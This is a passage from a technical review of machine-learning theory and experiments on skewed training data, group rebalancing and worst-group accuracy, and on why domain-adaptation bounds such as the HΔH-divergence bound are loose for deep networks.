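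Part of the remaining difference could never have been recovered, because the shortcut had made the skewed data easier. Sampling error probably accounts for some of the rest, because each of the two rarest combinations makes up 1.25 per cent of the training distribution, or at most about 40 of the 3,225 X-rays.

The choice of groups also affected fairness. With ordinary training, the $S$ group with the lower accuracy averaged 70.5 per cent. Balancing by $S$ lowered this slightly, to 69.4 per cent, and balancing by $A$ and $Y$ raised it to 77.9 per cent. A difference in accuracy between men and women is therefore not enough reason to balance the data by sex.

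Other experiments with spurious correlations also show large gains from rebalancing. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that rebalancing with the true group labels raises accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds to 85.8 per cent, from 57.3 per cent with ordinary training. Without group labels, a developer can give more weight to training images whose predicted label changes under a small perturbation, which raises worst-group accuracy to 80.8 per cent.

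Even extreme skew may reduce accuracy only slightly on an easier task. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a reweighting method on coloured digits. As the share of training examples that break the pattern falls from 20 to 1 per cent, worst-group accuracy falls only from 98.4 to 95.1 per cent. The error on a balanced test can't exceed the error on the worst group, so it is at most 4.9 per cent.

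Reweighting can do less when a network memorises its training data, because the weighted training error is then zero for any choice of weights. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models often classified every minority training example correctly and still did poorly on minority examples in the test.

### Mixtures other than equal parts

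Equal group sizes make the divergence term zero, but other sizes can work well too. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 343 mixtures of four groups for each of four datasets, and tested them all on balanced data. Many unbalanced mixtures did as well as the balanced one, and some did better. With so many models, a few would do better by chance.

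Their theoretical model helps explain the ties. Each input has one feature that follows the label and another that follows an attribute, both with bell-shaped noise. For every mixture, they find the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training distribution and then compute its balanced accuracy. An equal mixture gives 92.1 per cent, and a tenth of all mixtures reach at least 91.8 per cent. No mixture can beat an equal one in this model, because the best classifier for a balanced training distribution is also best for a balanced test.

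Training on some very unequal mixtures gives the same balanced accuracy as training on equal groups. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and 87.5 per cent of the examples with each label have the attribute. The attribute then carries no information about the label, so the best classifier ignores it and still has a balanced accuracy of 92.1 per cent. If the attribute instead matches the label in 87.5 per cent of the examples, the best classifier relies partly on the attribute, and its balanced accuracy is 88.7 per cent. In both cases two groups make up 43.75 per cent each and the other two 6.25 per cent each, so both mixtures are at a total variation distance of 0.375 from equal parts, but only the skew that links the attribute to the label lowers balanced accuracy.

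Pan and colleagues also use their model to calculate which change in the mixture would raise balanced accuracy fastest. They tested this on three starting mixtures, chosen because the model predicted a clear advantage over moving towards equal parts, and accuracy did rise faster than it did when moving towards equal parts. In a related test on a version of Waterbirds, repeating rare examples until the groups were equal raised the average group accuracy only from 76.6 to 76.8 per cent. Repeating them to reach the calculated mixture raised it to 82.1 per cent.

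The same table lists an average group accuracy of 77.7 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7 per cent for discarding examples until the parts were equal. An average can't be lower than the worst value, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

### When a group's share matters

So far the question has been how a skewed mixture affects the overall result on a balanced test. A developer may also want to know how much one group gains from a larger share of the data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, treated the composition of the training set as a choice and modelled the loss on a group as

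$$\text{loss}=\frac{c_1}{N_{\text{group}}^{\,p}}+\frac{c_2}{N_{\text{all}}^{\,q}}+c_3,$$

where $N_{\text{group}}$ is the number of examples from the group, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number, and the other symbols are constants for that group, estimated from experiments. The first term shrinks only with more data from the group, and the second shrinks with more data of any kind.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found this formula hard to fit because some groups hardly benefited from a larger share. They trained a network on a random sample and then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They did this for many attributes in four datasets, with nine runs for each share, and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy as its share increased. The slope is the estimated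 gain in accuracy when the group's share rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table shows some of them in percentage points, for fine-tuning the whole network and only its last layer. Accuracy here is the average over the two classes.

| Data | Groups | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | source collection | 12.9 | 2.0 |
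| Skin images | centre of the body or limbs | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Comments | sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | gender mentioned or not | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | male or female | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | white or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |

For comparison, splitting the data randomly gives slopes of up to 1 point in either direction when the whole network changes. The X-ray model did about equally well on women whether it was fine-tuned only on women or only on men.

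Three common explanations for such differences are that a group benefits more if it was rare in the original training data, if the original model did badly on it, or if its classes are unequal in size. None of these explanations held in every dataset. For the skin images, none of the three factors correlated significantly with the change in loss. For the comments, the change in loss had a correlation of 0.93 with original accuracy and an absolute correlation of 0.95 with class imbalance. Original accuracy also had a significant correlation of 0.52 with the change in loss for the X-rays.

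An experiment with MNIST is more decisive because it holds all three factors constant. The network has to tell even digits from odd ones. Red and green digits are equally common, easy and balanced between the classes, and so are digits above and below 5. Making the low or high digits rare in the fine-tuning data sharply reduced accuracy on them, but making the red or green digits rare hardly affected accuracy on those. The network can use what it learned from red 7s to classify green ones, but it can't classify a 7 if it has seen only digits below 5.

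### A bound on the effect of a group's share

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the network represents the groups differently, an idea they trace to the 2006 paper by Ben-David and colleagues. Let $Z$ be the features that a fixed network computes from an input. Suppose that, among test examples with the same label, the distributions of $Z$ in the two groups are at most ε apart in total variation. Take two classifiers that use these features, and write $\text{Acc}_1$ and $\text{Acc}_2$ for their accuracies averaged over the two classes. Theorem 5.3 then states that for each group $a$,

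$$|\text{Acc}_1(a)-\text{Acc}_2(a)|\le2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}_1-\text{Acc}_2|.$$

The proof compares each classifier's accuracy on a group with its overall accuracy. Among examples with a given label, the distribution of $Z$ is a mixture of the two groups' distributions, so each group's distribution is at most ε from the mixture. A classifier's accuracy on one group therefore differs from its overall accuracy by at most ε. Since this holds for both classifiers, their accuracies on the same group differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

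If the groups are equally common within each class of the test, each group is $\varepsilon/2$ from the mixture, and the 2ε becomes ε. There is no λ because the proof compares only examples with the same label, for which a classifier's mistakes are the same event in both groups. The proof also doesn't depend on how the classifiers were trained, so the theorem holds for any two classifiers on the same features, whatever the group proportions in their training data.

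Alloula and colleagues calculated the bound for every attribute from their estimates of ε. Most of the values lie between 0 and 0.25, well below the trivial bound of 1. For the skin images, all the values are above 0.5, even for random groups. That test set has only 1,000 images, of which 175 show malignant lesions, and estimates of total variation from small samples tend to be too high.

The estimates can also be far too low. The theorem uses the distance between the joint distributions of all the features, but Alloula and colleagues measured the distance for each feature separately and took the average. Suppose a network has 1,024 independent, normally distributed features, and the distance between the groups is 0.1 on each. The average is 0.1, but the joint distance is above 0.999. Real features aren't independent, so the effect may be smaller, but the calculated values aren't valid upper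 bounds.

The estimated separation still predicted which attributes mattered. Imaging attributes such as the view or scanner separated the X-rays more than demographic ones did, and they also had steeper slopes. In networks that were fine-tuned in full or trained from scratch, the correlations between separation and sensitivity to the group's share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The theorem limits the effect of a group's share when the groups are hard for the network to distinguish, but when they are easy to distinguish it allows a large effect, a small one or none, so it doesn't imply these correlations.

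To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty during the original training that pulled the average features of the groups together. For five X-ray attributes, the estimated distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope fell from 1 percentage point to 0. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 per cent, a much larger loss than the sensitivity the penalty removed. The penalty may also have changed the network in other ways that matter. The theorem can't explain the result either, because at a distance of 0.87 it allows any change in accuracy.

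A more practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which other teams had trained on more than a million images each. The distances between groups suggested that balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner would help more than balancing by gender or race. Balancing by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The correlations between separation and sensitivity for these models ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

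### Demographic groups in other data

Demographic balance matters more in some other kinds of data. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, trained 384 detectors of fake speech, using nine mixtures of male and female voices and 32 methods of faking a voice. For 31 of the 32 methods, the gender with less training data had the higher error. The table gives average error rates in per cent for detectors that used features from WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Each rate is measured at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally frequent.

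| Training data | Error on female voices | Error on male voices |
|---|---|---|
| all female, 25% of male | 1.21 | 3.15 |
| all female, 50% of male | 1.13 | 2.17 |
| all female, 75% of male | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| 75% of female, all male | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 50% of female, all male | 2.32 | 1.10 |
| 25% of female, all male | 3.29 | 1.17 |

Adding voices of the rarer gender halved the error on that gender and left the error on the other almost unchanged. The number of those voices and their share of the data rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which one reduced the error. Training on all the data from both genders gave errors of 2.23 and 2.18 per cent, which don't fit the pattern in the table, since this training set was larger and better balanced. Detectors trained only on female voices also had a higher error on female voices, at 2.78 per cent, than those trained on some male voices too.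 The two sets of runs may have differed in something other than the mixture.

These results are consistent with the idea that separation matters, since male and female voices sound different and WavLM captures a good deal about the speaker. Fursule and colleagues point out that when the training data were all female, the gap between the genders was about three times as large with WavLM as with a simple spectrogram. That comparison is less clear than it looks, because the spectrogram detectors made far fewer errors overall and their ratio of male to female error was higher than with WavLM.

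*FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares two training sets for fake-video detectors, each with 1,104 examples and the same mix of real and fake videos. One is demographically balanced and the other is 65 per cent male, with more than three times as many White people as Black people. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate and treated the groups more equally. Because the sets are equal in size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

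Results on medical data are more mixed. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, networks that outlined the prostate did best for both Black and White patients when the training data had equal numbers of each. But the test had only 32 pairs of patients, and the difference in performance between Black and White patients was significant only for the network trained without Black patients.

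The clearest evidence against a simple link between a group's share of the training data and accuracy on that group comes from intensive care. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and tested the models on 400 patients from the first. They repeated this across 12 American hospitals. Increases in an ethnic group's share of the training data were not significantly related to changes in accuracy on that group.

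Choosing similar hospitals did not help either. Tan and colleagues measured similarity by training a classifier to distinguish between two hospitals' patients, much as Ben-David and colleagues did for text. When they added only White patients or only Black patients to the training data, similarity had no significant correlation with the change in accuracy for that group at any hospital.

Their tests could have missed moderate effects. If a group has 60 of the 400 test patients and the model is correct for 90 per cent of them, chance alone moves the group's measured accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Each addition also changed the amount of data, the mix of groups and the hospital at once. A more similar hospital may reduce the divergence term, but patients much like those already in the data may also add little new information.

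Accuracy was closely related to a simpler quantity, the difference between the fraction of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the fraction who have it. This is partly arithmetic, because the difference can never exceed the model's error rate on the group.

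## Why the bound says little about deep networks

In the balanced tests by Alloula and colleagues, the networks' errors ranged from 13.5 to 34.1 per cent, while the bound allowed errors of 42 to 49 per cent. The theory can't give a much tighter bound for deep networks. The researchers set the group proportions themselves and knew that the labelling rule stayed the same, whereas a developer who has to estimate the bound's terms from samples will usually get a number far above 1.

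### What a large hypothesis class costs

To allow for sampling error in the divergence, Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues adds the margin

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$ and $m'$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain. The table gives its size at 95 per cent confidence.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Margin with 500,000 inputs per domain | Inputs per domain for a margin of 0.1 |
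|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.03 | 42,000 |
| Linear classifiers on 200 features (tagging) | 201 | 0.42 | 11 million |
| Linear classifiers for product reviews | 1,601 | 1.19 | 98 million |
| Networks with 25 million weights | taken as 25 million | 149 | 2.3 trillion |

The linear classifiers for tagging already have a margin of 0.42, which leaves almost no room below 0.5 for the source error, the divergence and λ. The earlier figure of 0.30 was for single classifiers, while 0.42 covers disagreements between two. Replacing the 4 with a 2, as the proof allows, would halve every margin. This would tighten the bound usefully for the tagger but make no practical difference for the network.

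ResNet50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights, and its VC dimension is probably much higher. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) cites a result that the VC dimension of such networks is at least of order $p\,l\log(p/l)$, where $p$ is the number of weights and $l$ the number of layers.

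The figure of 149 is partly the result of crude counting. Two samples of size $m'$ contain $2m'$ inputs, and no class can split these in more than $2^{2m'}$ ways. Using that number directly limits the margin to $4\sqrt{2\log 2}$, about 4.7. But neither margin is useful, because the divergence term cannot exceed 1.

The source error has a sampling problem too, but the developer can avoid it by measuring the trained network's error on held-out source data, as with any fixed classifier. Alternatively, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives non-vacuous bounds that need only the training set and apply to the trained network without modifying it, whereas most earlier ones applied to a compressed version. These bounds assume that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they can replace the source error term but can't cover a change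 in group proportions.

### Domain classifiers that memorise

Suppose someone randomly splits 20,000 different photographs from a single collection into two piles and trains a large network to tell which pile each photograph came from. Such networks can fit even random labels, so with enough training it will make no mistakes on these photographs. The procedure for estimating the divergence from a domain classifier's error then returns 2, the maximum, although both piles come from the same distribution and the true divergence is 0.

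The HΔH-divergence has the same problem. One network can output 0 for all 20,000 photographs, and another can output 0 for the first pile and 1 for the second. They disagree on every photograph in the second pile and none in the first, so half the HΔH-divergence between the samples is 1. Adding photographs helps only if there are too many for the network to memorise.

Testing the domain classifier on new photographs removes this error. For the two piles, the classifier would be wrong about half the time, so the estimated divergence would be close to 0. But like the proxy A-distance, this estimate reflects a single trained classifier, so it can be far below the divergence the bound needs. Breitholtz and Johansson rule out most published bounds for neural networks partly for this reason.

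Even the exact divergence may not help. Suppose every target photograph has a small date stamp in one corner and no source photograph does. A large class of networks will contain two that agree on all photographs without a stamp and disagree on all photographs with one. Half the HΔH-divergence is then 1, and the bound is vacuous for every network in the class, including one that ignores the stamp and classifies both domains perfectly. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) make this point in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* and propose comparing other classifiers only with the trained one. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likewise objects that the discrepancy can be at its maximum when generalisation is intuitively easy.

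### The limit for a change in group proportions

Skewed training data are a milder case, because the training and test distributions contain the same groups. The divergence term is $(\tfrac12-\pi)D$, where $\pi$ is the minority group's share of the training data and $D$, which is at most 1, measures how well pairs of hypotheses in $H$ separate the groups. A developer who knows $\pi$ can therefore use $\tfrac12-\pi$ as an upper limit on the divergence term without training a domain classifier or collecting unlabelled data.

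For large networks this limit is usually close to the true value. In the cow and camel photographs, $D$ is 1 as soon as the class contains one network that recognises the animal and another that recognises the background. The bound is then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12-\pi+\lambda,$$

which is below one half only if the source error and λ add up to less than π. With a minority share of 5 per cent, a network whose source error and λ add up to 4 per cent has a bound of 49 per cent, and a network with a source error of 0 still has a bound of at least 45 per cent. To get a bound below 10 per cent, the minority would have to make up more than 40 per cent of the training data, however accurate the network was.

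### Networks with no training error

Large networks often classify all their training examples correctly. If the developer uses the training error to estimate the source error, the bound is the same for all these networks, because the other terms depend only on $H$, the distributions and the sample sizes. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) note in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* that the divergence term "cannot distinguish between a random initialization and a carefully trained solution".

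Held-out source data would show some of the difference between two such networks. Suppose both classify the majority perfectly, but one misclassifies 60 per cent of the minority and the other 15 per cent. At a minority share of 5 per cent, their source errors are 3 and 0.75 per cent, so their bounds differ by 2.25 percentage points. On a balanced test, their errors are 30 and 7.5 per cent, a difference ten times as large.

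Differences of this size do occur. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how a model's size affects its error on the worst group, using Waterbirds and the hair-colour task in CelebA. For CelebA, they trained versions of a small ResNet with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

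The table shows the worst-group test error, in per cent, for ordinary training and for reweighted training, which gives every group the same total weight.

| Training | Size of model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | any | above 50 | about 44 |
| Reweighted | best small model | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Reweighted | large, with no training error | above 60 | 42.4 at best |

Larger models had a lower average error on both datasets. With ordinary training, the lowest average errors were 4.6 per cent on CelebA and 4.2 per cent on Waterbirds, both from models with no training error. The groups with the highest error were blonde men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. The large reweighted models classified every training example from these groups correctly but did badly on new ones.

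Sagawa and colleagues propose an explanation based on how many examples a model has to memorise. In their simulation, 300 of 3,000 training examples belong to the minority. Each example has 100 very noisy features that follow the label and 100 cleaner ones that follow the attribute. A model that uses the attribute fits the majority almost perfectly and has to memorise the 300 minority examples. A model that uses the label features would misclassify about 16 per cent of all examples because of noise, so it would have to memorise about 480. If training favours models that memorise less, it will favour the attribute. With equal groups, using the attribute would require memorising 1,500 examples, so the same preference would favour the label features.

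The simulation results were consistent with this account. When the minority made up 10 per cent of the data, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5 per cent, from a small model, while the largest models had errors of around 55 per cent. Large models did best on the worst group when the groups were equal in size, and they also did best when the researchers replaced the attribute features with noise. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that the worst-group error can be at least two thirds when the minority is extremely small and the model has enough noise features to memorise examples.

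Discarding majority examples worked much better than reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset with 3.4 per cent of the CelebA data. Its worst-group error was 15.1 per cent, but its average error was 11.1 per cent because it had far fewer examples to learn from. A network given ordinary training had an average error of 4.6 per cent but misclassified more than half of its worst group. If we treat the full skewed dataset as the source for both networks, the bound is 6.5 percentage points lower for the one given ordinary training.

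Later work has changed the conclusion about model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training with several image and text networks, with and without pretraining. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, and larger pretrained models consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. These findings are consistent with the earlier results, in which increasing model size hurt performance under reweighted training and ordinary training did poorly at every size.

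Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* that a larger model always improves minority performance in a setting with random features where the two groups follow different rules. Size alone therefore does not make a network worse for minority groups. The effect of size depends on the training method, the data and whether the network was pretrained, and the bound has no term for the training method or for pretraining.

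### Bounds computed for neural networks

Researchers have rarely checked how large these bounds are. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 papers that propose bounds for domain adaptation, including those by Ben-David and colleagues, and find that none computed its whole bound. Some computed individual terms, generally for simpler models than neural networks.

They then computed four bounds on two tasks designed to be favourable to the bounds. In both tasks, the source is a mixture of two datasets, a given input has the same label in both domains, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source.

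| | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, and MNIST-M, which has the same digits on photographic backgrounds | CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 |
| Source | mostly MNIST for 0, with a growing share of MNIST-M up to 9 | CheXpert plus 20% of ChestX-ray14 |
| Target | the remaining images | the other 80% of ChestX-ray14 |
| Task | 0–4 or 5–9 | "no finding" or some finding |
| Largest density ratio | about 11 | about 11 |

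The networks were LeNet-5 (a small image network), a fully connected network and ResNet50. Guarantees based on the VC dimension are useless for such networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson used PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The sampling term depends on how far this distribution is from a prior distribution, which must be independent of the data used to compute the bound.

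All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks when the prior used no training data. The researchers then trained each network briefly on part of the source data, centred the prior on the resulting weights, and computed the bounds on the rest. This brought some of the bounds below 1. The lowest requires target labels, so a developer couldn't compute it. A bound that weights source examples by their density ratios was nearly as low and needs no target labels, but the researchers assumed they knew the ratios exactly.

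These results show that a neural network can have a non-vacuous guarantee under a shift. However, the guarantee required a different theory of sampling error, a known shift and a bound without an HΔH-divergence. It also covers a network drawn at random from around the trained weights, not the trained network itself.

Sicilia and colleagues looked at the terms separately in an experiment with more than 12,000 models. Their data included handwritten digits and house numbers, photographs and drawings of objects, Amazon reviews, and pairs of text passages whose logical relation the model had to identify. They estimated the HΔH-divergence for each pair of domains and compared it with the difference between a model's source and target errors. They also estimated a version in which one of the two hypotheses is always the trained model. The table gives the rank correlations, which would be 1 if a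 larger divergence always went with a larger difference in error.

| Data | Any two hypotheses | Trained model and any other |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Text relations | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Photographs and drawings | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

The divergence estimates were more informative than a recent statistic for detecting shifts, whose correlation across all the data was 0.29. But for digits, many of the estimates were close to 1, the maximum on the scale used here, whether the error changed a lot or a little, so those estimates couldn't separate large changes from small ones. For photographs and drawings, one cluster of models had a divergence near 1 and a difference in error of about 0.4, while another had a lower divergence of about 0.8 but a larger difference of about 0.6.

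Sicilia and colleagues also estimated λ, the smallest achievable sum of source and target error, using target labels that a developer wouldn't have. When they measured both errors on the training examples, the sum was usually close to 0, and most values above about 0.3 came from text. When they used held-out examples to get an upper limit on λ, the values varied much more. The low sums on training examples are weak evidence that one rule suits both domains, because a network that can memorise both samples would reach a sum of 0 even if the labelling rules contradicted each other. A class of such networks would also maximise the divergence between the samples, so the bound would be no tighter.

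In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab also tested the theory of Ben-David and colleagues. They examined a large number of networks on three datasets and found that the theory did not tightly explain how well the networks did on new domains. Other measures predicted this well, including the entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the predicted probability is spread across classes. But Vedantam and colleagues point out that these measures have no theory behind them.

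### The bound as a guide to design

Many people who cite the bound would say they use it to decide what a training method should do, such as make the domains look alike, rather than to certify a model's performance. For that purpose its values can be far too large, as long as the better option gets the lower value. With the product reviews, for example, the distances between domains helped to choose the weights on source and target data even though the bound was vacuous. Sicilia and colleagues' correlation of 0.54 also suggests that the divergence often carries some information.

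Some papers claim more than the bound proves. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023), for example, concludes that minimising the bound's three terms will "provably reduce the target domain generalisation error". Minimising them lowers the upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. The paper notes in a footnote that the bound may be loose.

*Euclid's Gift* (2025) uses the corrected theorem to justify training vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning. It treats λ as negligible, on the grounds that larger models and more data should eventually produce a hypothesis that does well on both tasks. That may be true, but a larger hypothesis class has a divergence at least as large. A model good enough at both tasks can surely tell a geometry diagram from a photograph of a room. The class will then probably contain pairs of models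 that agree on the diagrams and disagree on the photographs, which makes the divergence large. Scaling up the models therefore can't make both terms small.

*MoASE++* (2026) uses the total variation theorem to support a method that keeps adapting a model while it is in use. In that theorem, the distance between the input distributions and the disagreement between the labelling functions are the same for every method. Unless the theorem is applied to learned features, a method can therefore lower the bound only by lowering the source error, which ordinary training already does.

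The bound also has a mixed record as a guide in experiments. Breitholtz and Johansson found that stopping training when a bound was lowest did not give the network with the lowest target error. The bounds did tend to be lower for the better of their three architectures, but they considered this inconclusive. Sicilia and colleagues found that domain-adversarial training on digits reduced the divergence by less than one might expect. The reductions were largest in the networks that stayed closest to their starting point, but it was less safe to assume that λ was small for those networks.

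Methods built for new domains also don't reliably beat ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the source domains. According to *ERM++* (2023), studies have shown that ordinary training can outperform most of the more complex methods when tuned properly. Not all of those methods rely on the bound, so this is only indirect evidence against it.

For skewed training data, the bound correctly implies that balancing the groups helps, but it gives no reason to prefer discarding majority examples to reweighting them. Both remove the divergence term, and reweighting has the smaller sampling error because it keeps all the data. A developer who followed the bound would therefore choose reweighting. For the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA, that choice would have meant a worst-group error above 60 per cent, instead of the 15.1 per cent from discarding majority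 examples.

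## Tighter bounds and what they say about skewed data

The corrected theorem gives nearly the same bound for a good classifier and a bad one. In the cow and camel photographs, the classifier that uses only the animal has an error of 0 on the balanced test and a bound of 0.45, while the one that uses only the background has an error of 0.5 and a bound of 0.5.

Researchers have proposed replacements for most terms of the theorem. For skewed data, a replacement helps if it lowers the bound for the animal rule while keeping the bound for the background rule at 0.5 or above. The figures below omit sampling error unless stated otherwise.

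### Discrepancy for general losses

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the HΔH-divergence to other losses. Classification error counts every mistake as 1, but a model that predicts house prices needs a loss $L$ that grows with the size of the mistake. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\text{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{D_T}L(h(x),h'(x))-\mathbb{E}_{D_S}L(h(x),h'(x))\bigr|.$$

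For classification error, the discrepancy is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. Between a skewed training set and a balanced test, it is again $\tfrac12-\pi$ times the discrepancy between the groups, where $\pi$ is the minority share in training. Suppose two price models in $H$ differ, on average, by 30,000 euros more on minority houses than on majority houses, and no pair has a larger gap. With a minority share of 5 per cent, the discrepancy between training and test is 0.45 × 30,000 = 13,500 euros.

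Mansour and colleagues also replaced λ. Let $h_S$ and $h_T$ be the best hypotheses for the source and the target. For classification, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, state the bound as

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h_T)+\varepsilon_S(h,h_S)+\text{disc}(D_S,D_T)+\varepsilon_S(h_S,h_T).$$

If source and target are identical, the new bound for the best hypothesis equals its true error, while the corrected theorem gives three times that error. But the new bound can also be looser than the corrected theorem's. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell-shaped classes whose proportions swap from 90:10 to 10:90, $h_S$ and $h_T$ disagree on 52 per cent of the source. The new bound is 0.07 + 0 + 0.55 + 0.52 = 1.14, the corrected theorem gives 0.93, and the true error is 0.49. For the photographs, the two bounds are the same.

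*Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (2014) notes that using the discrepancy doesn't require λ to be small. That is true of the distance, but the bound also contains $\varepsilon_T(h_T)$ and the disagreement between $h_S$ and $h_T$, which both depend on target labels. Taking the largest difference over only part of $H$ could also shrink the discrepancy, but according to *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023), nobody can estimate such local discrepancies in standard adaptation.

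The proof needs a loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Absolute error does, but squared error doesn't, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, doesn't either. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* gives a bound for losses that violate the triangle inequality, provided they never exceed some number $M$. The bound adds $M\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ to the training loss, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and source. In the running case this is $0.64M$ if the features and labels reveal the group. Total variation would add only $0.45M$, though the paper argues that KL is easier to estimate.

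### Averaging over classifiers

The HΔH-divergence depends on the worst pair of hypotheses. Germain and colleagues use an average pair instead. They consider a Gibbs classifier, which draws a hypothesis at random from a distribution ρ over $H$ each time it classifies an input. Let $d(\rho)$ be the probability that two independent draws disagree, and $e(\rho)$ the probability that both are wrong. On any distribution, the error of the Gibbs classifier is $\tfrac12d(\rho)+e(\rho)$, so

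$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\varepsilon_S(\rho)+\tfrac12\bigl|d_T(\rho)-d_S(\rho)\bigr|+\bigl|e_T(\rho)-e_S(\rho)\bigr|.$$

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the middle term, which is at most half the divergence term in the corrected theorem. Estimating the last term requires target labels. Germain and colleagues assume that this term is small and neglect it.

The photographs show the risk of neglecting the last term. If ρ puts all its weight on the background rule, two draws always agree, so the middle term is 0 and the entire increase in error, 0.45, is in the last term. Without that term, the formula gives 0.05 for a classifier with an error of 0.5. Here λ is 0, so the last term can be large even when a perfect shared rule exists.

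Their second bound is much better suited to skewed data. It uses the disagreement on the target directly, and applies a density ratio only to the probability that both draws are wrong:

$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\tfrac12d_T(\rho)+\beta\,e_S(\rho)+\eta.$$

β is the largest density ratio, and η is at most the probability that a target example could not occur in the source. A more general version replaces the largest ratio with a kind of average. In the running example, β is $1/(2\pi)=10$ and η is 0. The bound is 0 for the animal rule and 0.5 for the background rule, which are exactly their target errors.

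For a single classifier, this is the earlier density-ratio bound. With several classifiers, it can be much tighter. Suppose ρ is uniform over 100 classifiers, and each example is misclassified by exactly one of them. The Gibbs classifier then has an error of 1 per cent on every mixture. The density-ratio bound is 10 per cent, while the new bound is 1.1 per cent, because two classifiers drawn at random from ρ are both wrong only once in 10,000 times.

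The sampling term is also smaller for some classes of classifier, because PAC-Bayes bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ρ and the prior instead of the VC dimension. For linear classifiers whose weights are normally distributed around a vector $w$, with a prior centred on zero, that divergence is $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, regardless of the number of features. With $\lVert w\rVert=5$, 10,000 examples and an empirical error of 5 per cent, the source error is at most about 6.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The VC bound for 200 features would add 67 percentage points to the empirical error. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to the Gibbs classifier, but a majority vote over ρ can have up to twice that classifier's error.

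### Cells and sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, remove the hypothesis class from the bound. They divide the possible examples into $K$ cells and let $r$ be the most that the trained model's loss can vary within a cell. If the loss never exceeds $M$, and $\hat p_i^S$ and $\hat p_i^T$ are the fractions of the $n$ source and $n$ target examples in cell $i$, the target loss is at most the training loss plus

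$$M\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|\hat p_i^S-\hat p_i^T\bigr|+2r+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

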